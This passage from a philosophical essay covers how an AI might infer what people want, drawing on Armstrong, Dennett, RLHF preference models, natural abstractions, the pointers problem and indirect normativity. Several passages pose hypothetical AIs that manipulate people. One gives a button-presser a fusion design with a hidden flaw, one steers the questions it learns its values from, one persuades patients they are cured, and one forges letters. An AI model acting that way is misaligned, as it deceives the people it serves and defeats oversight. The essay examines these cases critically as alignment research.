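Armstrong replies that when we say somebody has certain preferences, we are choosing an interpretation for some purpose, not stating a fact about the world. He compares this to Dennett's intentional stance, except that we take the intentional stance to predict what people will do, and the preference stance to find out what they want so that we can satisfy it. He thinks other people's preferences feel like plain facts because evolution gave us all similar machinery for empathy. We predict other people partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which gives us their goals along with the prediction. Without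 this machinery, interpreting people the way we do would be very complicated. Similarly, "Thor is angry" is a far more complex theory of lightning than electromagnetism, although many people once found it natural. A superintelligent AI could predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that human beings are fully rational, and Armstrong says that "it would not be wrong."

This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that behaviour and simplicity don't determine what someone wants. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* describes a similar gap between the physical facts and the mental ones. But it assumes that there is a fact about what Karla wants, and concludes that decision theory isn't enough to find it. We can't tell from the gap alone which of these conclusions to draw.

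If we read Smith in Armstrong's example as fully rational, everything he does is what he wants to do. This reading makes manipulation impossible in the sense Mindermann and Armstrong suggest, where an AI manipulates someone by pushing them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. An AI that talked Smith into buying a whole crate of chocolate would have helped him get what he wanted. Most of us would take this as a good reason to reject the reading. But the reason is moral, since the reading predicts Smith's behaviour perfectly well, and so it supports Armstrong's claim that we can't choose between readings by prediction alone.

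### The assumption in Dennett's rule

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people often agree about what others want, so they infer that people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

Dennett's rule for attributing desires is an example. Its stock list of desires restricts the reward function, and its instruction to start by assuming perfect rationality restricts the planner. Together, these restrictions exclude three interpretations of Smith that no amount of watching him could rule out: that he wants nothing, that he hates everything he pursues, and that his only desire is to do exactly what he does.

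Dennett might answer that his rule rests on biology, because natural selection has made us want roughly what we ought to want. But if evolution sets the standard, Christiano's worry applies again, because the standard would be reproductive success and the other items on Dennett's list would matter only as far as they served it. Yet we put comfort and entertainment on the list because we value them for their own sake.

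The rule is also least helpful where an AI would need it most. Smith's pleasure in food and his wish to avoid pain are both on the list. When he eats the bar, we can conclude that he is less rational than we thought or that he likes chocolate more than we thought, and the rule doesn't determine which. Dennett remarks that irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" and sets them aside, but an AI that had to help Smith couldn't do the same.

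### Assumptions already in use

Developers of language models make assumptions like these whenever they train a model on human preferences. They show people pairs of answers and record which one they choose. A standard formula for the probability that someone chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the values that the person places on the answers, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If someone picks A 73% of the time, then β(r_A − r_B) is about 1. That fits a person with β = 1 who values A one point more than B. It fits equally well a person with β = −1 who values A one point less. Developers take β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

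Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one choice to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a known bias, and the researchers set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely to be biased gets 0.02 and hardly counts. The researchers tested the method on data that marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The resulting models chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without the adjustment.

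The tests used mistakes that have textbook corrections. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, who was a politically active student, and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But we can't look up in a textbook whether Smith's purchase is a mistake. Even in the clear cases, the language model's judgements were sometimes backwards for a whole type of bias. Horter and colleagues used twenty labelled examples of each type to find and reverse these errors, so people still had to determine which direction was correct.

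*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, and assumes that their choices improve with experience. This is plausible for a newcomer trying the restaurants in a city. If we apply it to Smith, who has bought chocolate for twenty years, it implies that he is an expert at getting what he wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether one can influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits a chosen formula. That would make the inference more accurate if it changed only how people express their preferences and not what they want, but choices alone can't confirm this.

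Armstrong has also proposed a way to build an account of a person's wants. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the method starts with "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons a person makes within their own picture of a situation. It sorts these into levels, so that Smith's wish not to crave chocolate would rank above the craving, and combines them from the top down. A machine using this method would presumably hide the bar. But giving priority to the higher level is again an assumption, and it isn't always a good one. A man whose upbringing made him ashamed of dancing may wish he didn't want to dance, and we might think he would be better off without the shame.

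Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour, even if we assume that an agent is competent and acts as well as it can. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learnt exactly how well two treatments work. They construct two models of the disease that both fit everything the AI has seen but disagree about patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. For these patients, the first treatment has a 20% chance of a good outcome and the second an 80% chance on one model, while on the other the chances are 80% and 40%. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose for them.

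A predictor with Christiano's full table could look up the choice. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful or fair the AI considers its own decisions. Their proof concerns AI systems, but if people fit its assumptions, a machine designed to avoid what Smith regards as harm could not identify that harm from his behaviour alone.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

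Brown and Jones, who bet on Dennett's rows of dots, also bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Each has an interpretation of what she believes and wants. These interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown is wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, Jones is wrong about something else, and each blames his losses on noise. Over the years they do equally well. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

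Suppose Brown is right about what she does. Dennett denies that this has to make Brown's interpretation the better one. Jones can treat the event as noise, with as much justification as Brown had for treating his own mistake about the lobster that way. However, an interpretation that needs more and more far-fetched stories to excuse its failures is wrong. Even so, two interpretations might both be brief and reliable over the long run and still disagree about something this important.

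Dennett grants that a closer look at Ella would have favoured Brown in the last moments, and perhaps earlier if it were detailed enough. But he argues that looking that closely would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and that Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore such details for the sake of a usable method. He concludes that one person's behaviour can contain two equally real patterns, and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

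Brown and Jones could both accept a neural-level predictor's complete forecast of what Ella will do and still disagree about what she wants. Dennett describes a similar case in a footnote. Two people agree about everything a machine will do, and agree that it sometimes makes errors, but they interpret it as carrying out different programs and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. Suppose a device answers 1 to 9 + 4 and 15 to 9 + 6. The 1 is an error if the device is an adding machine, but the 15 is the error if it counts hours on a 12-hour clock. Dennett says the question of which program the machine is really carrying out "has no answer".

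Brown's reading is that Ella wants to die and that the evenings she spends planning her summer don't show what she really wants, while Jones's is that she wants to live and that a suicide attempt would be a terrible lapse. An AI that prevented the attempt would be frustrating her deepest wish if Brown is right, but saving her from a mistake if Jones is. Dennett's rule supports Jones's reading, because it counts survival as a basic desire and requires a special explanation for a wish to die. But some people do have such an explanation, and the rule doesn't specify how good it has to be.

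The machine could also forecast how Ella would feel a year after being stopped. Her being glad would support Jones only if we assume that her later view counts for more than her present one. The machine's intervention would also have helped to produce that later view, and a sufficiently persuasive machine could make almost anyone glad about almost any outcome.

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep looking for an answer. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* reports that Lewis expected real indeterminacy only where a person's desires are themselves confused, as a compulsive thief's might be. If the physical facts and our principles left anything else indeterminate, he thought we had not yet found all the principles. On this view, an AI that is unsure about Ella should keep studying her and the principles of interpretation. If Dennett is right, it might search forever without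 finding an answer, and in the meantime it would in effect have chosen not to stop her.

The machine also cannot play safe without making assumptions. Suppose that handing Smith the bar is worth 1 to him and hiding it is worth −1, or the other way round. Whichever the machine does, it may end up two points below the best result. If it tosses a coin, its expected result is one point below the best. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general proof that if any reward function is possible, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

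Most people would stop Ella and talk to her afterwards, because if Brown is right they have delayed something she could still do, and if Jones is right they have saved her life. An AI could reason in the same way, without deciding between the two interpretations, by comparing the harm each action would do under each one. But it would first have to exclude all the other reward functions, including the one on which Ella wants to suffer as much as possible, and then give weights to Brown's and Jones's interpretations. If there were a fact about what Ella wants, the weights could be probabilities, and evidence could improve them. If there is no such fact, a weight of 70% for Jones is somebody's decision about how much his interpretation should count, not the probability that he is right.

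## How human wants fit into a machine's model of the world

Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella wants to live, but they agree about what lobsters, restaurants and summers are. A machine that models Ella neuron by neuron may have no variable for any of these things. In *The AI is the model*, the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner (2019) calls the model that an AI finds best for predicting the world its "native ontology". If that model is in neurons or particles, even a correct account of what Ella wants will use terms that the machine lacks.

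### Why one extra rule is not enough

Steiner argues that an AI couldn't capture human desires by learning the best model it can and then adding a rule that certain objects are people and have desires. Suppose a woman wants to eat a strawberry. The rule lets the AI note that she wants something, but it still has to describe what she wants using its native model, where a strawberry is about 10^24 atoms in a particular arrangement. She doesn't want that arrangement, because the berry next to it would do just as well, and she doesn't want any particular movement of her jaw. Steiner writes that "abstraction is contagious", because an AI that has a human-scale version of the woman also needs human-scale versions of "eat" and "strawberry".

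To the woman, a strawberry is something she can buy, wash or grow. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities affordances. A door affords opening and locking, and a burglar may also see it as something to get around. Steiner concludes that the AI needs a model of the woman's whole world in terms of what she could do with it. He compares this to an animal's *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as that animal models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and of mammals, which it recognises by smell and warmth, so a machine that served ticks would need a concept of warm mammals but not of strawberries.

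Steiner sees the same problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI treats whatever produces its data as an agent and tries to help it. The woman, the lamp, the wiring and everything that has ever acted on them together produce the picture from a kitchen camera. An AI that could model all this might treat the woman and her phone as the agent, or just half of her brain.

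Steiner also doubts that training for accurate predictions would produce the human-scale description. The native model is by definition the best predictor, and the human-scale description is meant to be different from it. If we kept improving the description's predictions, we would bring in facts about the woman's blood sugar and neurons, which help to predict whether she goes to the gym. After enough of these improvements, the description would no longer include a person who wants to go.

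Steiner is right about training without limits. But one could also reward a model for being brief, which on Dennett's view should favour beliefs and desires. Steiner thinks this would still leave too much open, because the psychological models that people use have changed over history, so there must be more than one efficient way to describe people. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because parts of those models have stayed the same. Homer's heroes think a god can put courage into a man's chest, but they also expect a thirsty man to look for water. A better reason to agree with Steiner is the theorem about planners and rewards, which implies that a brief model could contain all the right variables and still have somebody's wants reversed. Either way, the AI would need information from people about how they describe one another.

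### Whether any good learner would find strawberries

All this would matter much less if the native model contained strawberries anyway, and the AI researcher John Wentworth thinks it might. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he describes what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same concepts in our world, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. He adds that these concepts mostly consist of information that stays relevant far from its source. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but a dozen or so numbers for its position, orientation and lid cover nearly everything about it that could matter to someone across the room, because noise wipes out the rest on the way.

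One of his arguments is about how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and-white images of a million pixels. If a child had no prior idea of what concepts are like, somebody would have to go through the images one by one and say which of them show an apple. Babies learn the word after seeing one or two apples. This shows that babies already share something with the adults who teach them, but that may come from having human brains rather than from anything about apples. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this objection more generally, arguing that systems converge on the same abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike.

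Wentworth doesn't think good prediction requires these concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, and it would perform perfectly even though everything in between looked like noise. He expects the shared concepts to come from other pressures, such as selection for strategies that still work when the data change slightly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be alien to ours, at least "in the places which matter".

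Steiner instead complains, in the title of a post in his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, that one problem with natural abstractions is "there's too many of them". An efficient learner might find Smith's appetites, habits, principles and regrets, which are all natural and all a bit like values. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others, and that the most natural concept of human values is probably a minimal core shared by the various models of them. A commenter objects that this core is not what we wanted the AI to pursue. That seems right, because Smith's appetites and regrets share little besides some of their objects, such as chocolate.

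### What neural networks agree about

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, even those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. Researchers can test part of this hypothesis by giving photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, then comparing how each model arranges the items in its internal space.

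Some of the apparent agreement came from the size of the networks, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found. On several standard measures, networks with more dimensions score higher even when nothing connects them. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the items, so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. The convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, though not about how far apart the neighbours are. (If two unrelated networks each list the ten nearest neighbours of 1,001 items, the lists will overlap by 1% on average, so chance is easy to rule out here.)

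You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the local and global measures in this comparison also differed in another way. The local measure considered only which items are related, while the global ones also depended on distances. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that each pair of networks shared. The networks agreed on these links too, and more capable ones generally agreed more. When the researchers also required the links' lengths to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

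So networks converge on which things are related, but much less on how closely. That may be enough for strawberries, since a machine that places them among the other fruit and near jam could probably fetch one. It's less clear that this is enough for wants. Any model of Smith will place craving somewhere near preference, but whether to hide the chocolate from him depends on whether his buying it is closer to a craving or to a preference.

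*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar structure inside two models does not show that they represent the same things. The networks also learnt from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so their similarity may come from this shared human source. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) avoids captions by recovering a shared space directly from different people's brain activity, without pairing their responses to the same stimuli. But human brains are about as similar as any learners one could compare. None of this work compares a human-scale model with one whose variables are neurons or particles.

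### The pointers problem

In a 2020 essay, Wentworth called this difficulty the pointers problem, a name he took from the AI researcher Abram Demski. What people value depends on variables in their own model of the world, most of which they infer and never observe directly. He told AXRP that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. Yet people want more than to believe that the things they care about are as they wish. Someone whose brother went missing ten years ago wants him to actually be alive and happy, though they may never find out whether he is. An AI that served only our beliefs could go badly wrong. If it showed us pictures of possible futures and asked us to rank them, it might learn to keep massacres out of the news. To do better, it has to work out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the variables in ours.

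Sometimes something does. Suppose Mrs Gardner wants the dining room to be warm when the boss arrives, and the machine's native model of the room is a list of some 10^27 air molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that covers such cases. Let X₁ and X₂ be the air at the two ends of the table, and suppose that Mrs Gardner and the machine make the same predictions about both. The machine may use any hidden variable M that explains the whole connection between them, so that

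P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M).

Mrs Gardner's variable is the temperature, Λ. Either end of the table is enough to determine it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Everything the two ends have in common has to go through M, so Λ must also be a function of M. The machine's variables therefore determine whether the room is warm, however strange they are. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does this result. The theorem doesn't show how to translate the machine's variables into temperature, but in this case physicists already know that temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules.

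Some wants might pass the same test. Suppose that, reading people as we usually do, we could tell from what a woman does this term that she wants to finish her degree, and could tell the same from what she does next term. Any model that fully explains the connection between the two terms must then contain that want in some form. But the theorem does not cover a want that shows only once, as a sudden craving for a strawberry may. It also can't settle anything that behaviour leaves open, such as whether Smith buys chocolate from preference or compulsion.

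Suppose that Mr Gardner wants his grandmother's ghost to be content, and takes creaking floorboards at night as a sign that she isn't. Nothing in the machine's model corresponds to the ghost, and adding something that did would make the model worse. The machine could stop the creaking by laying a new floor, but he wants his grandmother to be content, and quiet boards are only his evidence that she is. It could also do nothing, since there is nobody to please, do whatever would please the ghost if she existed, or tell him that there are no ghosts and help with whatever he wants after that. If he lights incense for her partly because the neighbours do and partly because he likes the smell, some of what he wants doesn't depend on the ghost existing.

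The choice may hardly matter for one wish among many. It could matter more in a community whose members think that one should be honest, work hard and not murder one's relatives because this keeps the ancestors happy. A member who learnt that no ancestors are watching might not trust what he then concluded about how to live. The AI could predict exactly how he would revise his values, but he might still not want it to act on the revised values.

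Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that keep one another going, as poor sleep and low mood might, rather than a single hidden condition. An AI could understand how all these problems affect one another, and treat them better than any doctor, without having a variable for depression. Its patients could reasonably trust its judgement of how they were doing over their own, as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist's. But if its goal were for them to *believe* that their depression had gone, persuading them might be easier than treating them.

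### Whether there is one set of values to point to

Commenting on Wentworth's 2020 essay, Steiner said that one part of the problem is easier in reality than in Wentworth's simplified version, which assumes a person with a single true set of values. Real people have no such set for an AI to maximise, he argued, so we can only ask the AI to model people in a way we find acceptable and to satisfy the values in that model. Wentworth answered that people use several levels of description, but that this is quite different from having several models of the world. Steiner said he meant the descriptions that others apply to people. He compared them to fractions that approximate pi: 22/7 is good, 355/113 is more precise but harder to remember, and neither is the true one.

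Wentworth replied with the example of a robot that he has programmed with a goal. Someone who described the robot at the level of its circuits might attribute a different goal to it than someone who described its code. But when Wentworth talks about the goal he programmed, it is clear which one he means, because his own concept fixes the level of description.

Neither comparison quite works. Both fractions approximate the same number, so we can say how far off each one is, but Steiner denies that values have any equivalent of that number. The robot's goal is clear because Wentworth wrote it down before anyone tried to interpret the robot, and nobody did that for Ella. Wentworth could still say that each of us means something definite by "what Ella wants", but even if Brown and Jones both do, it doesn't follow that they mean the same thing.

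### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an AI that replaces its model of the world and then finds that its goal no longer makes sense. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its old model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it should now keep constant.

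De Blanc's proposal applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over its distribution.

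To find φ, he also uses a map back, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and chooses the two maps so that each model can imitate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The maps should make this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

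Here D measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in front of A₀ and A₁, which would make the matrices the wrong size. This version follows his description in words.)

He tried it on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are actually five places. The best of ten computer searches matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore gets a value of 1 and the other places get 0, as one would hope. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the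 second place, the same map would make the middle place worth about a half, and it is hard to say whether the agent ought to want that.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally feasible for large models. It also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions. In the corridor example, a map that reversed the corridor would fit just as well if the two models didn't share labels for left and right. A woman with eyes and hands and a machine with a brain scanner don't share sensors or actions. Someone would also have to write down her picture of the world as a set of matrices and assign a value to each state before using the method on her.

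Mr Gardner's ghost shows another limit. In his picture of the house, she is always either content or restless, so φ has to map every real state of the house to one of these or a mixture of them. It cannot map any state to "there is no ghost". The best match will be based on the sounds, with silent nights counted as "content", and the machine will lay the new floor.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) takes up a related idea, treating world models as devices that turn inputs into outputs and studying approximate mappings between them. De Blanc suggests another approach: finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

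### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Even a perfect translation would only let the AI know what people want, and a good swindler uses the same knowledge against his victims. The machine in the kitchen might have a variable for how much the woman wants milk, much as language models have variables for what characters believe, and use it only to improve its forecasts. A forecast can be correct whether or not she gets her milk, so training for accuracy does not reward the machine for fetching it.

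The gap remains when the AI has a goal that involves people. For example, a man might train an AI to get him to press a button as often as possible, then promise to press it if the AI designs a fusion power plant. The AI may understand exactly what he hopes for and still give him a design with a side effect that he won't notice until he has pressed the button.

Steiner says the human-scale model must therefore be connected to the AI's planning. Engineers could do this directly if they knew where the AI stored the variable for what people want, and in what format. Otherwise they would have to rely on questions and examples. But an AI that pursues what people want and one that pursues whatever earns it good marks will behave alike as long as people mark correctly. Where people make mistakes, the AI that pursues marks will do better in training.

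Yudkowsky, replying to Wentworth, doubts that current machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if that direction translates fairly compactly into the AI's own concepts. He treats this as a separate worry from whether the AI's concepts are alien, and guesses that it accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth.

Steiner thinks there may in principle be a function that captures people's values and could be extracted from the human-scale model once and for all for the planner to use. But it would have to score whole histories of the world, because people care about how long things last and how they change, and it would be far too big to construct or use. In practice, the planner would have to keep going back to the human-scale model, until one could no longer say where the values ended and the planning began. He concludes that engineers should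 not try to build human values as a separate part, because the whole AI would have to embody them. He also admits that he has said almost nothing about how to build such an AI.

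## Whether respect for people could rest on something else

Steiner's AI would have to consult a human-scale model of what people want for as long as it ran. An AI might instead protect some better-defined state of the brain, keep people out of pain, leave the question of what people want to a simulated person, or follow rules of conduct as a good lawyer does. With any of these approaches, the AI itself would seem not to need to attribute beliefs and desires, though in some cases someone else would still have to.

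### If neuroscience replaced desire

People's claims on one another can still hold after the theory used to state them has been abandoned. A customer who had paid an alchemist for gold did not lose his claim to it when chemists stopped believing in the spirits of metals. Churchland expected neuroscience to discard desire as chemistry had discarded those spirits. A follower of his could say that Smith's claims on his neighbours will still hold too, restated in terms of whatever neuroscientists find in Smith's brain.

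The customer kept his claim because he and the chemists could still point to the gold. A brain state can ground a claim like Smith's only if some outcomes satisfy it and others don't. Those outcomes must include things outside his skull, such as whether the bar is still on the counter. Smith must also be able to be wrong about whether the state is satisfied, because otherwise his neighbours could meet his claim by deceiving him.

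Churchland's "solids" moving through a space of four or five dimensions have none of these features, at least as he describes them. A theory might predict exactly where a solid will go next, but nothing satisfies or frustrates a position in space. Saying that Smith is "for" whatever happens in the region towards which the solid tends to move would not give anyone a duty to help Smith, because a marble in a bowl also tends towards a region and nobody owes it help in getting there.

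Neuroscientists might instead find states that do have these features. Where we now say Smith has one desire for chocolate, they might find a dozen separate pulls, such as one towards sweetness and one towards repeating what he did last week. We could respect these pulls, and perhaps respect Smith better than we do now, by selling him something sweet that doesn't give him hives. But a state that aims at an outcome, and that can be satisfied or frustrated, is still a desire, whatever the new theory calls it. The theory would revise belief-desire psychology, as physicists revised their account of light, without abolishing it.

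Churchland also sketched futures in which much less of it survives. In one, people talk in a new system of signs whose strings are neither true nor false. In another, implants connect people's brains directly, much as some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two hemispheres of one brain, and libraries hold recordings of neural activity instead of books. People in these societies might treat one another very well. But it is hard to see how anyone in the first could lie, since nothing they said could be false. In the second, people would be connected much like the hemispheres of one brain, which don't need each other's permission, so it isn't clear who would have a claim against whom.

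In reply to Churchland, Dennett agrees that predictions from physics override those from the intentional stance wherever the two conflict, but he says they are less portable and the computing they require is "usually unbearable". If a successor theory barely improves on a neuron-by-neuron list, he expects people to ignore calls to give up beliefs, as they ignore radical philosophers who tell them to give up tables and chairs. This is convincing about human beings. A nurse can tell in seconds that a stranger wants a drink of water, and a theory she had to run on a supercomputer could not replace that. But a machine with vast computing power can do this computing, and if it already has a scan of everybody, it has little use for a portable theory.

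Part of the reply still holds, because people need to use the theory too, not just the machine. Suppose the machine promises to keep forty variables in Smith's brain within certain limits. Smith can't tell whether it is doing so, or object that the limits are wrong. Doctors also protect us in ways we don't understand, but we can usually say what we went to the doctor for and whether we got it. If the machine alone could state Smith's claims, Smith would have no way to hold it to them.

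Neuroscience may also fail to tell us what a person wants. Christiano thinks that enough progress in cognitive science might tell us, but that we are much more likely to learn that our question "wasn't well defined". He asks what we would do then, but does not give an answer.

### Reading welfare from the brain

An AI could ignore desires and look after feelings. Hives hurt whatever Smith believes about them, and pain matters in babies and animals, who can't tell anyone what they want. *The Interests of Digital Minds* contrasts kicking a dog with kicking over a small pyramid of pebbles. Nobody can wrong the pyramid, because it can't feel pain or disappointment and has no preferences that anyone could frustrate. Suppose the AI attends only to the feelings. A scanner gives it the state b(t) of a person's brain at each moment, a function h turns that state into a number for how good or bad it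 feels, and the AI tries to maximise the total

W = Σₜ h(b(t)).

Nothing in this formula refers to beliefs or desires. Scientists would first have to find h, presumably by scanning people while they reported how they felt. Trusting those reports means crediting people with true beliefs about their feelings, but scientists might need the reports only at the start. Early thermometer makers could check their instruments against what felt hot or cold, and thermometers now work without anyone feeling anything. If scientists discovered what makes a brain state painful, an AI could apply h to a newborn baby, who can't report feelings. Of all the substitutes, this one comes closest to doing without belief and desire.

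It does so by leaving out a great deal. Suppose a woman with a missing brother, like the one in Wentworth's example, receives a cheerful letter every month, apparently from him. In one case he writes the letters, and in the other he is dead and the AI writes them. If her brain goes through the same states in both cases, W is the same, however good the scanner is, but her wish for him to be alive comes true only in the first case. Nozick made a similar point in the 1970s by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought we would have reason to stay out of it, partly because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

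A hedonist can answer that the woman is equally well off in both cases, because what she never finds out can't harm her. That may be right about welfare, but she would object to the forgery if she knew about it, and not only because finding out would hurt. If the hedonist agrees that the AI has wronged her, W can't be the reason.

Adding up moments also misses wants that stretch over time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of wanting to keep a promise, which is hard to express as a reward for each momentary state of the world. A man might promise a dying friend that he will finish building the friend's boat, and then hate every hour of the work. Whether he is keeping his promise depends on what he said last year, but today's scan shows only cold and boredom, so the AI could raise W by making him forget his friend.

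Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Smith is disposed to choose chocolate and likes the taste, but judges that he would be better off without it. An AI that maximised W would weigh the pleasure of the taste against the pain of the hives, and would probably hide the bar. Smith might be grateful, but the same AI would sedate a dying woman who has refused morphine to be awake when her children arrive.

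### Simulating a person and asking

Another proposal leaves the whole question of what is good to a simulated human being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a process that would work out an AI's goal, instead of stating the goal directly. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise version, in which an emulation of a person is placed in an imagined environment with powerful resources and left to think. The AI then adopts whatever values the emulation decides on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal to be "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. His *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to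 be after idealised reflection.

Such a goal is attractive because one can define it in terms of neurons and a computer. The AI doesn't need the concept of a want, because the simulated person already has it. She can spend a thousand years considering whether to hide Smith's chocolate, and the AI only has to do what she decides.

But the AI has to identify what she has decided. Suppose she finishes by typing a program that scores every possible future, and the AI tries to bring about the one with the highest score. It can run her program without taking it to mean anything, but then it will follow a program with a misplaced minus sign just as it would a correct one. It will also follow whatever she typed if she fell asleep on the keyboard or lost her mind after centuries alone. To reject such outputs because they aren't her answer, the AI must treat her typing as an attempt to report a conclusion,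 and so attribute a belief and an intention to her.

Even the literal version depends on her beliefs and desires, and the AI can do without belief-desire psychology only because she and the designers use it. She has to understand that high scores mean good futures, know what the AI will do with the program, and want to answer well. The designers must consider all this when they choose a person and write her instructions. She will also think about Smith and Ella in the ordinary way, asking what they want and whether they are making a mistake.

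The word "idealised" is a further problem. Anyone would change a good deal in a thousand years, and the designers want the changes that come from thinking, not those that come from loneliness or a clever bad argument, but the simulation represents all of these only as changes in her brain.

An AI could ask real people instead, but it might influence their answers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values by asking questions could manipulate what it learns. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. A neural-level predictor could work out in advance which wording would get a yes. The people would really have given those answers, so a record of them would not show the manipulation.

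### People inside the machine

A simulation that thinks for a thousand years as a person would may itself be a person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "mind crime" for cases where an AI mistreats beings that exist within its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated people with fully functioning simulated brains to see how real people would react. As he suggests, most of us would probably call this horrific if the simulated people are conscious and suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they aren't.

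The worry applies to prediction as well as to asking. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes an AI that considers thousands or millions of hypotheses about a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. If running a hypothesis about a suffering Fred produces suffering, the AI creates a great deal of it, and it erases those Freds whenever new evidence rules them out. The same objection applies to a machine that reruns the Gardners' evening to learn what could have been different. If the evening lasts four hours and the machine runs it a million times, the simulations add up to more than 450 years of life for each Gardner.

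One can't safely ask the AI to settle which programs are people by predicting what we would conclude after long thought, because making that prediction might require it to run people. Yudkowsky proposed a more cautious test that would label a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It could label any number of harmless programs "don't know", as long as it never labelled a person "definitely not a person". But to be useful, it would have to give the "definitely not a person" label to some programs that predict people well. Belief-desire psychology has an advantage here that is unrelated to accuracy, because a machine that predicts Mr Gardner from a few sentences about what he believes and wants is very unlikely to have created anyone, while one that simulates all his neurons may have created another Mr Gardner.

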